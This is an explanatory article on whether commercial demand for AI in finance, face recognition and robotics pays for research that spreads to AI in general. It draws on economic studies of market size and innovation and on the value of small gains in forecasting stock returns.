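# How commercial demand in finance, biometrics and robotics drives AI progress

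## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is expensive to develop, and part of the money comes from customers who want it to do one particular job a little better. Trading firms want better price forecasts, border agencies and phone makers want software that recognises faces with fewer mistakes, and warehouses want robots that drop fewer parcels. Since at least the early 1990s, writers on the future of AI have argued that such demand pushes the technology forward, because each improvement sells and the sales pay for the research that brings the next one.

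Spelled out, the claim is a chain with four links:

1. A small improvement in what an AI system can do earns money for whoever makes it.
2. Some of that money pays for more research.
3. The research produces further improvement.
4. Some of the improvement reaches AI in general, beyond the product that paid for it.

Sales fund research, which improves products and leads to more sales. A company could repeat this cycle for decades, getting steadily better at sorting parcels, without affecting the rest of AI. The claim about AI progress therefore also requires advances to spread beyond the industry that produced them. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold, so rising sales, for instance, don't prove that research is growing.

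A small improvement here means a marginal gain in how well a system does a task it can already do to some degree. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains. It contrasts a long series of software upgrades, each worth 1 percent, with a single upgrade that takes a system from the level of a chimpanzee to roughly that of a human. If 1 percent gains compound, about seventy of them double a system's performance. The claim is about small steps like these, and it requires somebody to want to pay for each one.

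Research needs people, data and compute, which is the processing power for training and running AI systems. If compute is too expensive, a technical improvement can have no commercial value. For decades, ordinary laboratory computers were too weak to steer a robot well. Supercomputers could have done better, but in *Robots, After All*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) explains why using them would have been pointless. A mobile robot's computer could at best replace a human driver, whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour.

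"AI in general" now mostly means general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which developers train on broad data and people can use for many tasks. A spillover is a benefit of research that reaches people or products other than the ones that paid for it. For example, a method from face recognition might later help a hospital read scans. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a general reason to expect many spillovers. It classes AI with steam and electricity as a technology with uses across industries, continuous improvement and strong ties to other inventions, and observes that the greatest economic impact of such technologies often comes from the secondary innovations they enable. That reasoning is mostly about benefits that flow from AI into fields such as medicine or transport, but the claim also requires benefits to flow from the industries back into AI.

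### Where the chain can break

Mobile robots are a clear case of an improvement that earned almost nothing. From the late 1980s, small companies built robots that steered by bar codes, walls and doorways, whereas older machines had followed wires under the floor. According to Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, many industrial customers were eager to use them for transport, floor cleaning and security patrols. Most lost interest when they realised that every installation and every change of route took expensive work by a specialist who was hard to find. Customers also routinely rejected robots that ran flawlessly for a month and then rolled over an employee's foot or fell down the stairs, because they wanted six months between such accidents. A robot that had gone from one week between accidents to four was still unsaleable, so the value of a small gain depends heavily on the kind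 of market.

Sales may also hold up while little of the money goes to research, since a firm can pay its profits out to shareholders or cut its prices. And research may grow before there are sales to fund it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) ties forecasts of very advanced AI partly to the capital the field has attracted, which comes from investors betting on later sales. Governments can also fund research before it leads to a product. Moravec expected commerce to drive progress in robotics, yet the US defence research agency DARPA supported his mapping software from 1999 to 2003, before he took it to market.

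Whether more research yields more improvement depends partly on how hard the remaining problems are, and AI itself may make them easier. The economist Anton Korinek, in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), cites a 2023 experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished coding tasks 56 percent faster, and points out that the programmers of future AI systems get the same help. The loop can therefore also run through better tools, without extra revenue. It is hard to say how strong the whole loop is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with economic feedback included and gives a condition under which the acceleration sustains itself, but leaves estimating that condition from data to future work.

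The last link, from commercial progress to AGI, can fail even when the commercial products succeed. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described such a case while considering how his forecast of superhuman machines might turn out wrong. In his scenario, people never manage to automate the design work that further hardware progress requires. Commercial signal processing becomes "awesome", but superhuman machines never arrive. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues on philosophical grounds that general intelligence has requirements at several separate levels, from computation to institutions, and that an advance at one level is not by itself progress at the others. If that is right, better face matching need not bring AGI closer. A weaker version of the link would still hold, because methods, data and chips that one industry paid for could be used in general-purpose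 models, even if those models fell short of AGI.

### Three kinds of customer

Finance, biometrics and robotics make good test cases because their customers reward improvement so differently.

In finance, the buyers are hedge funds, banks and specialist trading firms. Many build their own systems, so "buying" AI often means paying for researchers, data and compute. The systems forecast where a price is going, over anything from a fraction of a second to several months, and trade on that forecast. A slightly better forecast is right slightly more often, or slightly sooner, than those of other firms trading on the same information. Even an accurate forecast is worth very little if everyone else already has it.

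Biometrics is the business of identifying people by physical features such as fingerprints, irises and, most relevant to AI, faces. Governments buy face recognition for borders, policing and identity documents, while phone makers and banks use it to give customers access to their phones and accounts. The core algorithm compares two images and scores how alike they are, and the buyer decides how high the score must be to count as a match. A slightly better algorithm makes fewer errors at a given threshold. One such error is a miss, where the system fails to find a person who is in the database. Cutting the miss rate from 2 percent to 1 percent prevents ten thousand misses in a million searches for people who are in the database.

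Robotics has the most varied buyers, including car plants, warehouses, hospitals and households. They buy a machine and the software that lets it see, move and handle things. A slightly better robot can grip more kinds of object, finish a job faster, or work longer before a person has to step in. As the mobile robots showed, a buyer may have no use for any of these gains until the robot can work unsupervised.

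### The idea in forecasts of advanced AI

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) contains an early form of the argument. The best robots of the day cost as much as houses, ran on computers about equal to an insect's nervous system, and were profitable only in a few niches such as spray painting, spot welding and electronics assembly. Moravec wrote that those few uses "are encouraging research" that would slowly lay the base for much larger growth. Two years later, Vinge emphasized rivalry. He thought the economic, military or artistic advantage of "every advance in automation" was so compelling that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

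By 2000 Moravec had described nearly the whole chain, along with a business plan. The plan began with a basketball-sized navigation unit that could turn existing industrial vehicles into robots. He counted ten thousand guided vehicles, a hundred thousand cleaning machines and possibly a million fork-lift trucks as candidates. Income and experience from these would lead to a home vacuum cleaner at about $1,000, with a hundred million potential customers. Its success would attract competitors and investment, the vacuum cleaners would gain arms, and sales, quality and capability would rise together in a "mutually reinforcing spiral". He also predicted a version of the spillover, in which robots would become "a driver rather than a mere beneficiary of general technical development".

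He expected the spiral to produce broadly competent household robots by about 2010. In 2003 he repeated the passage almost word for word but moved the date to 2020. He had co-founded a company that February to sell self-navigating carts. Robot vacuum cleaners became a mass product, but the broadly competent robots arrived by neither date. The early steps went roughly as he had predicted and later progress was far slower, which suggests that a growing market is not a reliable guide to when more capable robots will arrive.

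Others gave money a place in a mathematical model. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, started from two assumptions. The computing power that a fixed sum buys, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W. And knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, since better computers help to design their successors. Together these give dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then added spending on computing, N, and let it grow exponentially too, at a rate g. Knowledge now grows as dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W, and the solution is W = W₀·exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)], a curve whose growth rate is itself growing exponentially. (The formula Kurzweil printed is a little different and works out to an exponential in t squared, which is slower than the "double exponential" he announced.)

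Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* calls the law "fundamentally an economic theory", in a passage that TCS Daily (2005) highlighted. But the model contains little economics. Spending rises on a preset schedule, regardless of what computers can do or whether anyone wants them, so the model assumes that sales lead to research and cannot test whether they do. It also covers only hardware, and Kurzweil thought human-level AI would need the right software as well as enough hardware.

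"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, lists economic incentive among the forces that could speed up the arrival of AI. They argue that as specialised programs approach human ability in more fields, demand will grow for machines that replace workers more cheaply and reliably. Muehlhauser invited comments on the chapter in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* while it was under peer review, and a preprint was out by the end of March 2012. One reader questioned another item on the list, massive datasets, noting that larger disks let people store more data but asking where the useful data would come from. A similar doubt applies to economic incentive, because employers may want cheap machine workers for a very long time before anyone knows how to make them.

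Sotala and Yampolskiy extended the argument. Specialised AI often needs major changes or a complete redesign before it can do a new task, which makes automation costly. As machines take over the easier tasks, work that requires flexibility makes up a growing share of the economy, so the reward for building a flexible system rises. Unlike a spillover, this route to general AI does not require specialised systems to contribute any techniques, only to raise the price that a general system would fetch. The paper's examples include government customers as well as firms. In 2000, for instance, the US Congress instructed the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010. The paper also mentions automated trading, but as a hazard, for its part in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010.

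In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the claim, interest in a promising AI project makes it grow until it drives most of its own improvement. *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a post from an online reading group on his book *Superintelligence*, accepts that interest brings more effort but doubts that it brings nearly enough, because projects often attract more effort and do not usually come to rival the rest of the world as a source of what they need. More recent work often takes the incentive as given. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), explicitly assumes strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities and focuses on what kind of system those incentives favour. The assumption is reasonable for his purpose, but it means that the many forecasts support the claim less than their number suggests, since few of them measured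 what an improvement earned or where the earnings went.

### Why it matters

If commercial demand drives progress step by step, AI can keep improving without a decisive discovery. Moravec thought his path "demands no great theories or insights" because evolution had reached intelligence through small steps, each producing a viable animal, and engineers could do the same with viable products.

Progress would also not depend on a single sponsor. In Moravec's account of the field's early decades, Cold War budgets put the AI programs of the early 1960s on the supercomputers of the day. When AI's promise faded in the 1970s, the field got by on old hardware for a decade, while the weapons laboratories kept upgrading. Thousands of customers in unrelated trades are less likely to lose confidence all at once. The progress they pay for is also harder to follow from outside. Korinek, who wants economists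 to track research breakthroughs as a sign of approaching AGI, concedes that the overall effect of many small advances is difficult to appreciate.

Customer demand would also influence what gets built, though not always as customers intended. In Carlsmith's example, people will pay well for tables, but the only cheap way to make one is from flammable wood. This creates an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would have paid the same or more for a fireproof one. Similarly, a warehouse that wants parcels moved may end up paying for a robot that can plan and act on its own, if that is the cheapest way to move them.

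## When does a paying market produce more research?

How much a company spends on improving an AI system depends on how much extra revenue the next piece of research would bring in, compared with what that research costs. A company that earns more from a better system therefore does not automatically spend more on improving it.

A simple model makes this precise. A firm buys x units of research, such as months of a researcher's time, at a price of c each. The research gives its product a quality q(x), which rises with x, though each further unit usually adds less than the one before. The firm has M customers, and each pays v(q) for a product of quality q, so revenue is M·v(q). Leaving other costs aside, the firm keeps adding research until

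M · v'(q) · q'(x) = c

Here q'(x) is the quality that one more unit of research adds, and v'(q) is how much more each customer pays per unit of extra quality. Multiplying these two by the number of customers gives the revenue from one more unit of research. The firm stops adding research when that revenue falls to the price of the unit.

A firm that can raise money from investors will fund any research it expects to pay for itself, whatever its profits were last year. Having plenty of cash gives a firm no commercial reason to fund research that won't pay for itself. Past sales matter mainly where outside money is hard to get, or because investors use them to judge what a better product could earn.

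Suppose customers run a million documents through a program that misreads 4 percent of them. Each error costs the customer $10, and the developer can charge that amount for every error it removes. Halving the error rate to 2 percent is worth $200,000, the next halving $100,000 and the one after that $50,000. If each halving takes $80,000 of research, the developer pays for two and stops at 1 percent. If the market doubles to two million documents, the third halving is worth $100,000, so the developer goes on to 0.5 percent and its research spending rises by half, from $160,000 to $240,000.

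If research then becomes twice as hard, each halving costs $160,000. The developer again stops at 1 percent, but getting there now costs $320,000, so it spends more than before on a worse product. In other cases harder research leads firms to spend less, so research spending is a poor measure of progress.

### Three kinds of payoff

The shape of v determines whether small improvements are profitable. When the payoff is relative, a firm earns more by being better than its rivals, however small its lead. Near a tie, v' is very large because a tiny improvement can win customers from a rival. The rival has the same incentive, so both firms keep paying for small improvements even if they end up level again and earn no more than before. Trading on price forecasts comes closest to this case.

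Revenue from general-purpose models also depends heavily on how they compare with rivals. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models by changing one line of text. A model version that was among the top tenth in capability when it arrived lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and after a year it kept about 4 percent, though the model itself had not changed. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and price cuts accounted for almost none of it.

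By their estimates, if two models have the same price and differ only in capability, a lead of a tenth of a standard deviation brings about 30 percent more usage. Buyers on this marketplace switch unusually easily, so companies with long contracts probably respond less. These are also shares of a fast-growing market. Revenue on the platform grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned nearly as many dollars as before.

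By the same estimates, three quarters or more of what developers spend on new versions in a year goes to replacing capability that competitors have made obsolete. This spending only maintains their commercial position, but each replacement is also a better model. The data, methods and infrastructure that a developer carries into its next version hold their value for longer, with its lead over rivals shrinking by roughly 40 to 50 percent a year. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this competition attracts too little investment, because the revenue firms take from one another is smaller than the benefit customers get without paying for it. That result assumes a particular form of demand and simple pricing.

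A cost-saving payoff is proportional to the errors or labour that an improvement removes, as in the document example. Even a small improvement earns something, whether or not it beats a rival. But as errors become rare, there is less left to save, so research tends to fade unless the number of uses keeps growing. Much of the demand for face recognition offers the buyer this kind of payoff. The seller may still face a relative payoff if the agency gives the whole contract to the company whose system makes the fewest errors.

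With a threshold payoff, the reward stays near zero until a system is reliable enough to use, as with the mobile robots that customers rejected after a month without accidents. Below the threshold, v' is zero, so the stopping condition gives a firm no reason to take even one step. The firm has to compare the total cost of reaching the threshold with the total reward instead. If a robot needs five more improvements at $1 million each, a market worth $4 million in total supports none of them, while one worth $6 million supports all five. Doubling a small market may therefore produce no research. Someone also has to fund the early improvements before any customer pays.

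Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, derive such a threshold for AI at work. In their model a worker can use an AI tool but has to spend time supervising it. Let χ be the amount of work the tool produces per hour of supervision, and g the hours the worker would need to do one unit of the same mix of tasks unaided. The tool can help only if χ·g is greater than 1. If writing a report takes two hours and checking the tool's version takes two and a half, the product is 0.8 and the tool is useless. Cutting the checking time to 2.2 hours changes nothing, whereas cutting it to 1.9 makes the tool potentially worth using. (It also has to produce something the job needs more of.)

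The model covers who adopts AI, not who pays to develop it, but it does show how thresholds can produce a fairly smooth market. The threshold depends on the worker's skills and the job, so it differs from person to person, and just above the entry point small gains in capability bring in many new users. A developer that can sell first to the customers with the lowest thresholds may earn something from each improvement, even though each customer's need is all-or-nothing. Robot makers can do this only if some buyers will accept a much less reliable machine than others will.

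### Do larger markets attract more invention?

Demand-pull is the idea that the size of the paying market determines how much innovation occurs. It owes much to the economist Jacob Schmookler's 1966 book *Invention and Economic Growth*. According to Scherer's *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982), Schmookler thought that the ability to invent is widespread and follows profit. A larger market makes invention more profitable and gives inventive people more chances to run into problems that need solving.

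To test this, Schmookler counted US patents on machinery and equipment according to the industry that would use them. He covered up to 23 industries, including railways, glass, sugar and tobacco, over several periods between 1936 and 1950. Industries that invested more in equipment attracted more patents, roughly in proportion, and investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation. When he sorted patents by the industry that made the invention and compared them with its sales, the link was only half as strong. Schmookler attributed this to firms in fields with rich scientific knowledge, such as chemicals and electronics, producing more inventions per dollar of sales. On this view, demand largely determines what inventions are for, but which industries make them also depends heavily on scientific knowledge.

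By the late 1970s, several studies of individual firms had also concluded that market demand was the main influence on innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed them in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and judged many of the findings invalid. Most of the studies defined demand so broadly that it included other influences, which could make demand appear to explain almost any successful product. They also examined very different things, so their results did not support a single conclusion, and they neglected the supply side, meaning what science and engineering had made possible.

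Scherer dealt with part of this problem by having four students read more than 15,000 patents that 443 large US companies had received in 1976 and 1977, and code where each invention came from and which industries would use it. Across 245 manufacturing industries, invention was still linked to demand, but less strongly than Schmookler had found. An industry with 10 percent more investment had about 7 percent more equipment inventions aimed at it, and investment explained roughly 40 to 55 percent of the variation. For inventions of new materials, demand explained only 15 to 20 percent. Schmookler's sample had leaned towards older industries and covered at most 8 percent of US patents, which may partly explain why he found a stronger link.

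Neither study could rule out that inventions had increased demand, rather than the reverse. A wave of good inventions gives an industry a reason to buy new equipment, and better products have larger markets. Researchers needed markets that had grown for reasons unrelated to invention. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used American drug markets, which changed in size as the population aged. New drugs have very little effect on the number of 45-year-olds. As the baby boomers reached middle age, the market for drugs used by middle-aged people grew, while the market for drugs used by young people declined.

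They divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and calculated each category's potential market in every five-year period from 1970 to 2000. They multiplied each age group's total income by the share it spends on the category, then added up the results. They held these shares constant so that the measure would change only with the population and its income. Then they compared the measure with the number of drugs the US regulator approved.

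A 1 percent larger potential market was associated with about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs. But actual use also grew by about 4 percent for each 1 percent of growth in the potential market, so innovation rose roughly in proportion to the actual market, much as Schmookler had found. Controlling for public research funding hardly changed the result, which partly answers the complaint about neglecting supply. However, leaving out antibiotics cut the estimate for non-generic drugs by more than half and made it statistically insignificant.

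Other studies also link larger markets to more drug development, but not always as strongly. Acemoglu and Linn describe work by Amy Finkelstein on policies that made vaccines more profitable, such as a 1991 recommendation that all American infants be vaccinated against hepatitis B. Clinical trials for the affected diseases increased. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues) estimates that a 1 percent larger market brings only about 0.25 percent more new drugs. *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins) examines an earlier stage, biomedical research. It studies the effect of Medicare Part D, which extended public insurance for older Americans to prescription drugs, and finds no causal link between market size and research in the following decade.

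Larger markets do seem to bring more new products, with estimates ranging from a 0.25% to a 1% increase for each 1% increase in market size. The evidence that they also speed up the underlying science is much weaker. If AI is similar, buyers of face recognition or robots will more readily get better versions of existing methods than new methods.

### More research, or different research?

Acemoglu and Linn warn that their estimates concern how research is divided among drug categories. The method compares categories within each period, so it detects research moving towards growing markets whether or not the total rises. When they also counted overall changes from one period to the next, the estimated response to 1 percent of market growth fell from 3.82 percent to 0.22 percent. Some of the drop comes from other changes over time that affected approvals, so 0.22 percent isn't a clean estimate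 of the effect on total research either. Still, a market can apparently influence what researchers work on much more than how much research gets done.

The theory of directed technical change explains how prices and market sizes steer research. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces. The price effect favours inventions that help with whatever is scarce, because scarce things are expensive. If warehouse workers are hard to find, a machine that saves their labour is worth more. The market size effect favours inventions that work with whatever is abundant, because more people will use them. The easier it is to substitute one input for another, the less a shortage raises prices, and the more the market size effect dominates. *Directed Technological Change* (Acemoglu, 2016), a set of lecture slides, adds that the market size effect will often be the more powerful of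 the two.

Air conditioners are an example of invention changing direction. In a study that Acemoglu and Linn cite, the typical model on sale at Sears became much cheaper between 1960 and 1980 but hardly more efficient. Over the next decade, its cost barely changed and its efficiency improved greatly. The study attributes this shift to higher energy prices. Engineers worked on air conditioners throughout, but the improvement that buyers would pay for changed.

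Demand redirects research without adding to it when the total supply of people and equipment is fixed and they can move between uses. Suppose a hundred researchers can work on either face recognition or robotics, the two markets are the same size, and each doubling of staff adds the same amount of quality. Fifty researchers then work on each. If the market for face recognition doubles, the stopping condition is met with about 67 researchers there and 33 in robotics, and everyone's pay rises by half. Robotics loses a third of its researchers even though demand from its customers hasn't changed. If both markets double, pay doubles, but nobody moves and the total amount of research stays the same.

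If firms could instead hire any number of new researchers at the old wage, face recognition would grow from fifty people to a hundred and robotics would stay at fifty. The amount of research a paying market adds therefore depends heavily on how many additional capable people a higher wage attracts.

### Scarce researchers

Most of the evidence suggests that extra research money brings in few extra researchers. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending goes to salaries. Using US survey data on the pay of scientific staff, he found that government research spending raised wages significantly, particularly in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column that discusses his findings, reports no such rise for mining, civil, industrial and chemical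 engineers, whose work had little to do with defence. Part of any increase in research spending therefore went to paying more for the same work. Goolsbee calculated that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30 to 50 percent too high.

Higher wages also affect firms that receive none of the money. If a defence programme bids up the pay of electrical engineers, a computer maker has to match it or do less research. Economists call this crowding out, and a rich private customer can cause it as easily as a government. A trading firm that doubles its offers to machine learning researchers raises costs for robotics companies and universities.

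More recent figures suggest that the supply of inventors has become less responsive to rewards. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, combined US patent records since 1970 with stock market estimates of each patent's value. When the average value of patents in a field rose by 1 percent, only 0.14 percent more inventors applied for patents there. At that rate, doubling the rewards would bring in about 10 percent more inventors. The response fell from 0.17 percent in the years up to 1995 to 0.07 percent from 1996 to 2019.

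These figures include inventors who switch from other fields, so money seems to do little even to redirect research, let alone expand it. Drug research, by contrast, responded strongly, possibly because drug companies could see the baby boomers coming decades ahead. The patent data also end in 2019, before AI systems could do much research themselves. If AI systems can replace scarce researchers, a richer market could buy more research, and less of its money would go into pay.

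### Firms with something to lose

The firm best placed to develop a better product may have little reason to, even when researchers are available and the product would be profitable. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from its current system and could earn $12 million from a much better one. It would gain only $2 million a year by replacing its own product, while a newcomer would gain the full $12 million. Acemoglu and Linn credit this "replacement effect" to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who described it in 1962. In their model, the effect is so strong that the firm with the best drug does no research and only challengers try to improve on it.

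The gap between a newcomer's incentive to innovate and an established firm's is narrower when the improvement is small. The established firm can cut the price of its old product, which limits what a newcomer can charge for a slightly better one. The replacement effect therefore discourages established firms from pursuing large improvements more than small ones.

Incumbents may also hire researchers to keep others from hiring them. In the model of Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, an established firm hires more researchers than it otherwise would to drive up wages, so that fewer newcomers can afford to compete. The strategy works best when researchers are scarce and good ideas are hard to find. In US data, higher research spending by an industry's established firms was followed by fewer new companies and slower productivity growth. This is a correlation, but one would expect the opposite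 if all research spending were equally productive.

Lehr (2026), in *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about wages. He finds that large employers with power over the market for inventors hire fewer of them to hold down pay, which reduces US growth by an estimated 0.12 percentage points a year. The two papers disagree about whether dominant firms hire too many researchers or too few, and the answer may differ between industries. In both accounts, a dominant firm's research budget is a poor measure of how much progress its customers are paying for.

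The replacement effect is probably weak for AI models at present. In the OpenRouter data, a developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third of the share that an older version lost, depending on how closely customers regarded them as substitutes. Rivals took most of the rest. A developer that held back a better model to protect revenue from its old one would therefore soon lose much of that revenue anyway. It has more revenue to protect in uses where customers switch slowly. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading version lost half its share of programming work in nine weeks but took seven months to lose half its share of role-play.

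## What is a slightly better prediction worth in finance?

Monthly stock returns are mostly noise, so even a good forecast explains very little of them. It can still be worth a lot of money. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, show why with a short calculation about an investor who divides money between the stock market and a safe asset. Each month, stocks return more or less than the safe asset by

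r = μ + x + ε

Here μ is the long-run average, x is the part that a forecaster can know in advance, and ε is the part that the forecaster can't. Both x and ε average zero. R², the share of the variance of r that comes from x, measures how much the forecast predicts. S is the Sharpe ratio of an investor who has no forecast, which is the average excess return divided by the standard deviation of that return.

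The investor wants a high return and dislikes variance, and so maximises expected return minus γ/2 times the variance, where γ measures the dislike of risk. Without the forecast, the best plan is to hold the same share of stocks every month, which earns S²/γ on average. With the forecast, the investor holds more stocks when x is high and fewer when it is low. This earns (1/γ)·(S² + R²)/(1 − R²), so the proportional gain from having the forecast is

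[R²/(1 − R²)] · [(1 + S²)/S²]

When R² and S are both small, this is close to R²/S². A very small R² can therefore matter, because the square of a monthly Sharpe ratio is also very small. If S is 0.11, S² is about 1.2 percent. A forecast with an R² of 0.4 percent then raises the average excess return by about 34 percent, and one with 0.5 percent raises it by about 42 percent. Campbell and Thompson's own example, a forecast that compares share prices with average company earnings over ten years, has a monthly R² of 0.43 percent and raises the return by about 36 percent.

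An R² of 0.4 percent means a correlation of only 0.06 between forecast and outcome. If returns follow a bell curve, such a forecast correctly predicts whether a month will be better or worse than average about 52 percent of the time. Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, put the figure for quantitative investing at 50.75 percent and added that "you can make billions that way", in a remark cited in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021).

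The formula also gives the dollar value of a small improvement in prediction. For an investor with $10 billion and a γ of 3, raising R² from 0.4 percent to 0.5 percent adds about $40 million a year in expected return, and about half of that only makes up for the extra risk. For an investor with $10 million, the same improvement adds $40,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for one researcher.

### What the formula leaves out

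Part of the 34 percent comes from taking larger positions. An investor who scales them back to the original level of risk gains roughly 15 percent. The formula also allows unlimited borrowing and bets against the market, so Campbell and Thompson repeated the exercise for an investor with a γ of 3 who could hold between 0 and 150 percent of the portfolio in stocks. The forecasts were commonly worth about half a percent of the portfolio per year. That figure excludes trading costs, though Campbell and Thompson thought half a percent could cover a good deal of extra trading.

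The calculation also ignores rivals, which is a more serious omission. It takes prices as given, as if nobody else had the forecast. If many investors expect high returns next month, they buy now, which raises the price and leaves less return to collect. Campbell and Thompson make a related point, warning that regressions with a large R² "would be too profitable to believe". Chen and Velikov, in *Zeroing in on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, argue that published predictors of stock returns may earn much less in future than in the historical data, because most studies ignore trading costs and because investors learn.

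Checking whether a forecast works is also very hard. If the true R² is 0.4 percent, a forecaster needs about 1,000 months of returns, or more than eighty years, for the usual statistical test to have a 50 percent chance of distinguishing skill from luck. Distinguishing an R² of 0.5 percent from one of 0.4 percent takes far longer. A fund may be willing to pay $40 million a year for that improvement but be unable to check whether it got it.

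### Machine learning and individual stocks

Forecasting thousands of separate stocks provides many more results to learn from. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), by Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu, is the best-known academic test. It used monthly returns on nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. The paper compared several types of model, using 94 characteristics of each company and general economic data, and tested the forecasts on the last thirty years. The best model, a small neural network, had an R² of 0.40 percent on data it had not seen, compared with 0.16 percent for a simple regression on three characteristics.

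They then built portfolios that each month bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and bet against the tenth with the lowest. With more money in larger companies, the neural network's portfolio earned 2.26 percent a month and had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.35. (The monthly ratio of 0.11 above is about 0.38 in annual terms.)

But an investor in 1987 could not have done this, because many of the 94 characteristics became known as predictors only when researchers published them later. In *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-picked characteristics with more than 18,000 signals built mechanically from company accounts, which investors could have had at the time. They tested neural networks and boosted regression trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees. They also tested the much cruder method of ranking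 the signals each year by past performance and betting on the best against the worst.

| Annual Sharpe ratio | Same amount in each stock or signal's portfolio | More in larger companies |
|---|---|---|
| Gu, Kelly and Xiu, trees | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Gu, Kelly and Xiu, neural network | 2.45 | 1.35 |
| Li and colleagues, trees | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| Li and colleagues, neural networks | 0.74 to 1.16 | 0.16 to 0.70 |
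| Li and colleagues, simple ranking | 1.60 | 1.17 |

When Li and colleagues used published signals in their own models, the models matched or beat the earlier results, so the inputs explain most of the gap. The simple ranking also beat both kinds of machine learning on the same raw signals. A trading firm may therefore gain more from people who choose and prepare data well than from a more advanced learning algorithm.

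Some of these profits would also be hard to earn in practice. In *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, Avramov, Cheng and Metzker find that the profits shrink considerably without very small companies, companies in financial distress or periods of high market volatility. Reasonable trading costs reduce them further, because the strategies involve frequent trading and extreme positions.

*Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (Barendse and Cheng, 2026) revisited the setting of Gu, Kelly and Xiu and allowed for the fact that a model's forecasts are uncertain estimates. The largest gains from long-short portfolios, which bet on some stocks against others, remained statistically significant. But none of the strategies that moved money in and out of the market as a whole significantly outperformed any of the benchmarks.

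### The dispute over very large models

If bigger models forecast better, finance has a reason to pay for them and for the compute to run them. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) argues that bigger models do forecast better. It gives a proof that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations, and reports supporting results for the US stock market. The paper came from researchers at Yale and the hedge fund AQR. At least six papers had challenged it by August 2025, according to *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025).

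The most surprising version of the model starts with 15 variables, such as the ratio of dividends to share prices and last month's market return. It takes thousands of random combinations of them and passes each through a sine and a cosine, which produces 12,000 features. It then fits a weight for each feature using only twelve months of returns. Infinitely many sets of weights fit those returns perfectly, so the model uses the set with the smallest weights. Trading on its forecasts would have done well in later months.

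Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what such a model does. When there are far more features than months, its forecast is just a weighted average of the last twelve returns. The weights depend on how much each past month resembles the current one, with resemblance measured roughly by

k = exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between the values of the 15 variables in the two months. Most of these variables change slowly, so the latest months are usually the most similar and get the most weight. The model therefore tends to buy after the market has risen, which is an old strategy known as momentum. When the variables jump around, distances grow and the weights shrink, so it also backs away from the market in turbulent times. According to Nagel, the combination happened to be profitable in the historical data, and the model never learned that it was.

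He tested this by altering the returns so that rises tended to precede falls. A model that learned from its data should have reversed its bets, but this one kept betting that rises would continue, and lost money. He then went back to the original returns and scrambled the 15 variables, removing most of their information about future returns but keeping their slow movement and their calm and turbulent periods. The profits were nearly the same as with the unscrambled variables.

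Malamud and Kelly (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the challenges "have little bearing" on their theory or findings. They also distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity. One critic had found that averaging the forecasts from many random sets of features before measuring performance removes large models' advantage. According to Nagel, they answer that an average of many small models is in effect a large model. That seems a fair response to this objection, but it doesn't explain why the model bet the wrong way on the altered returns.

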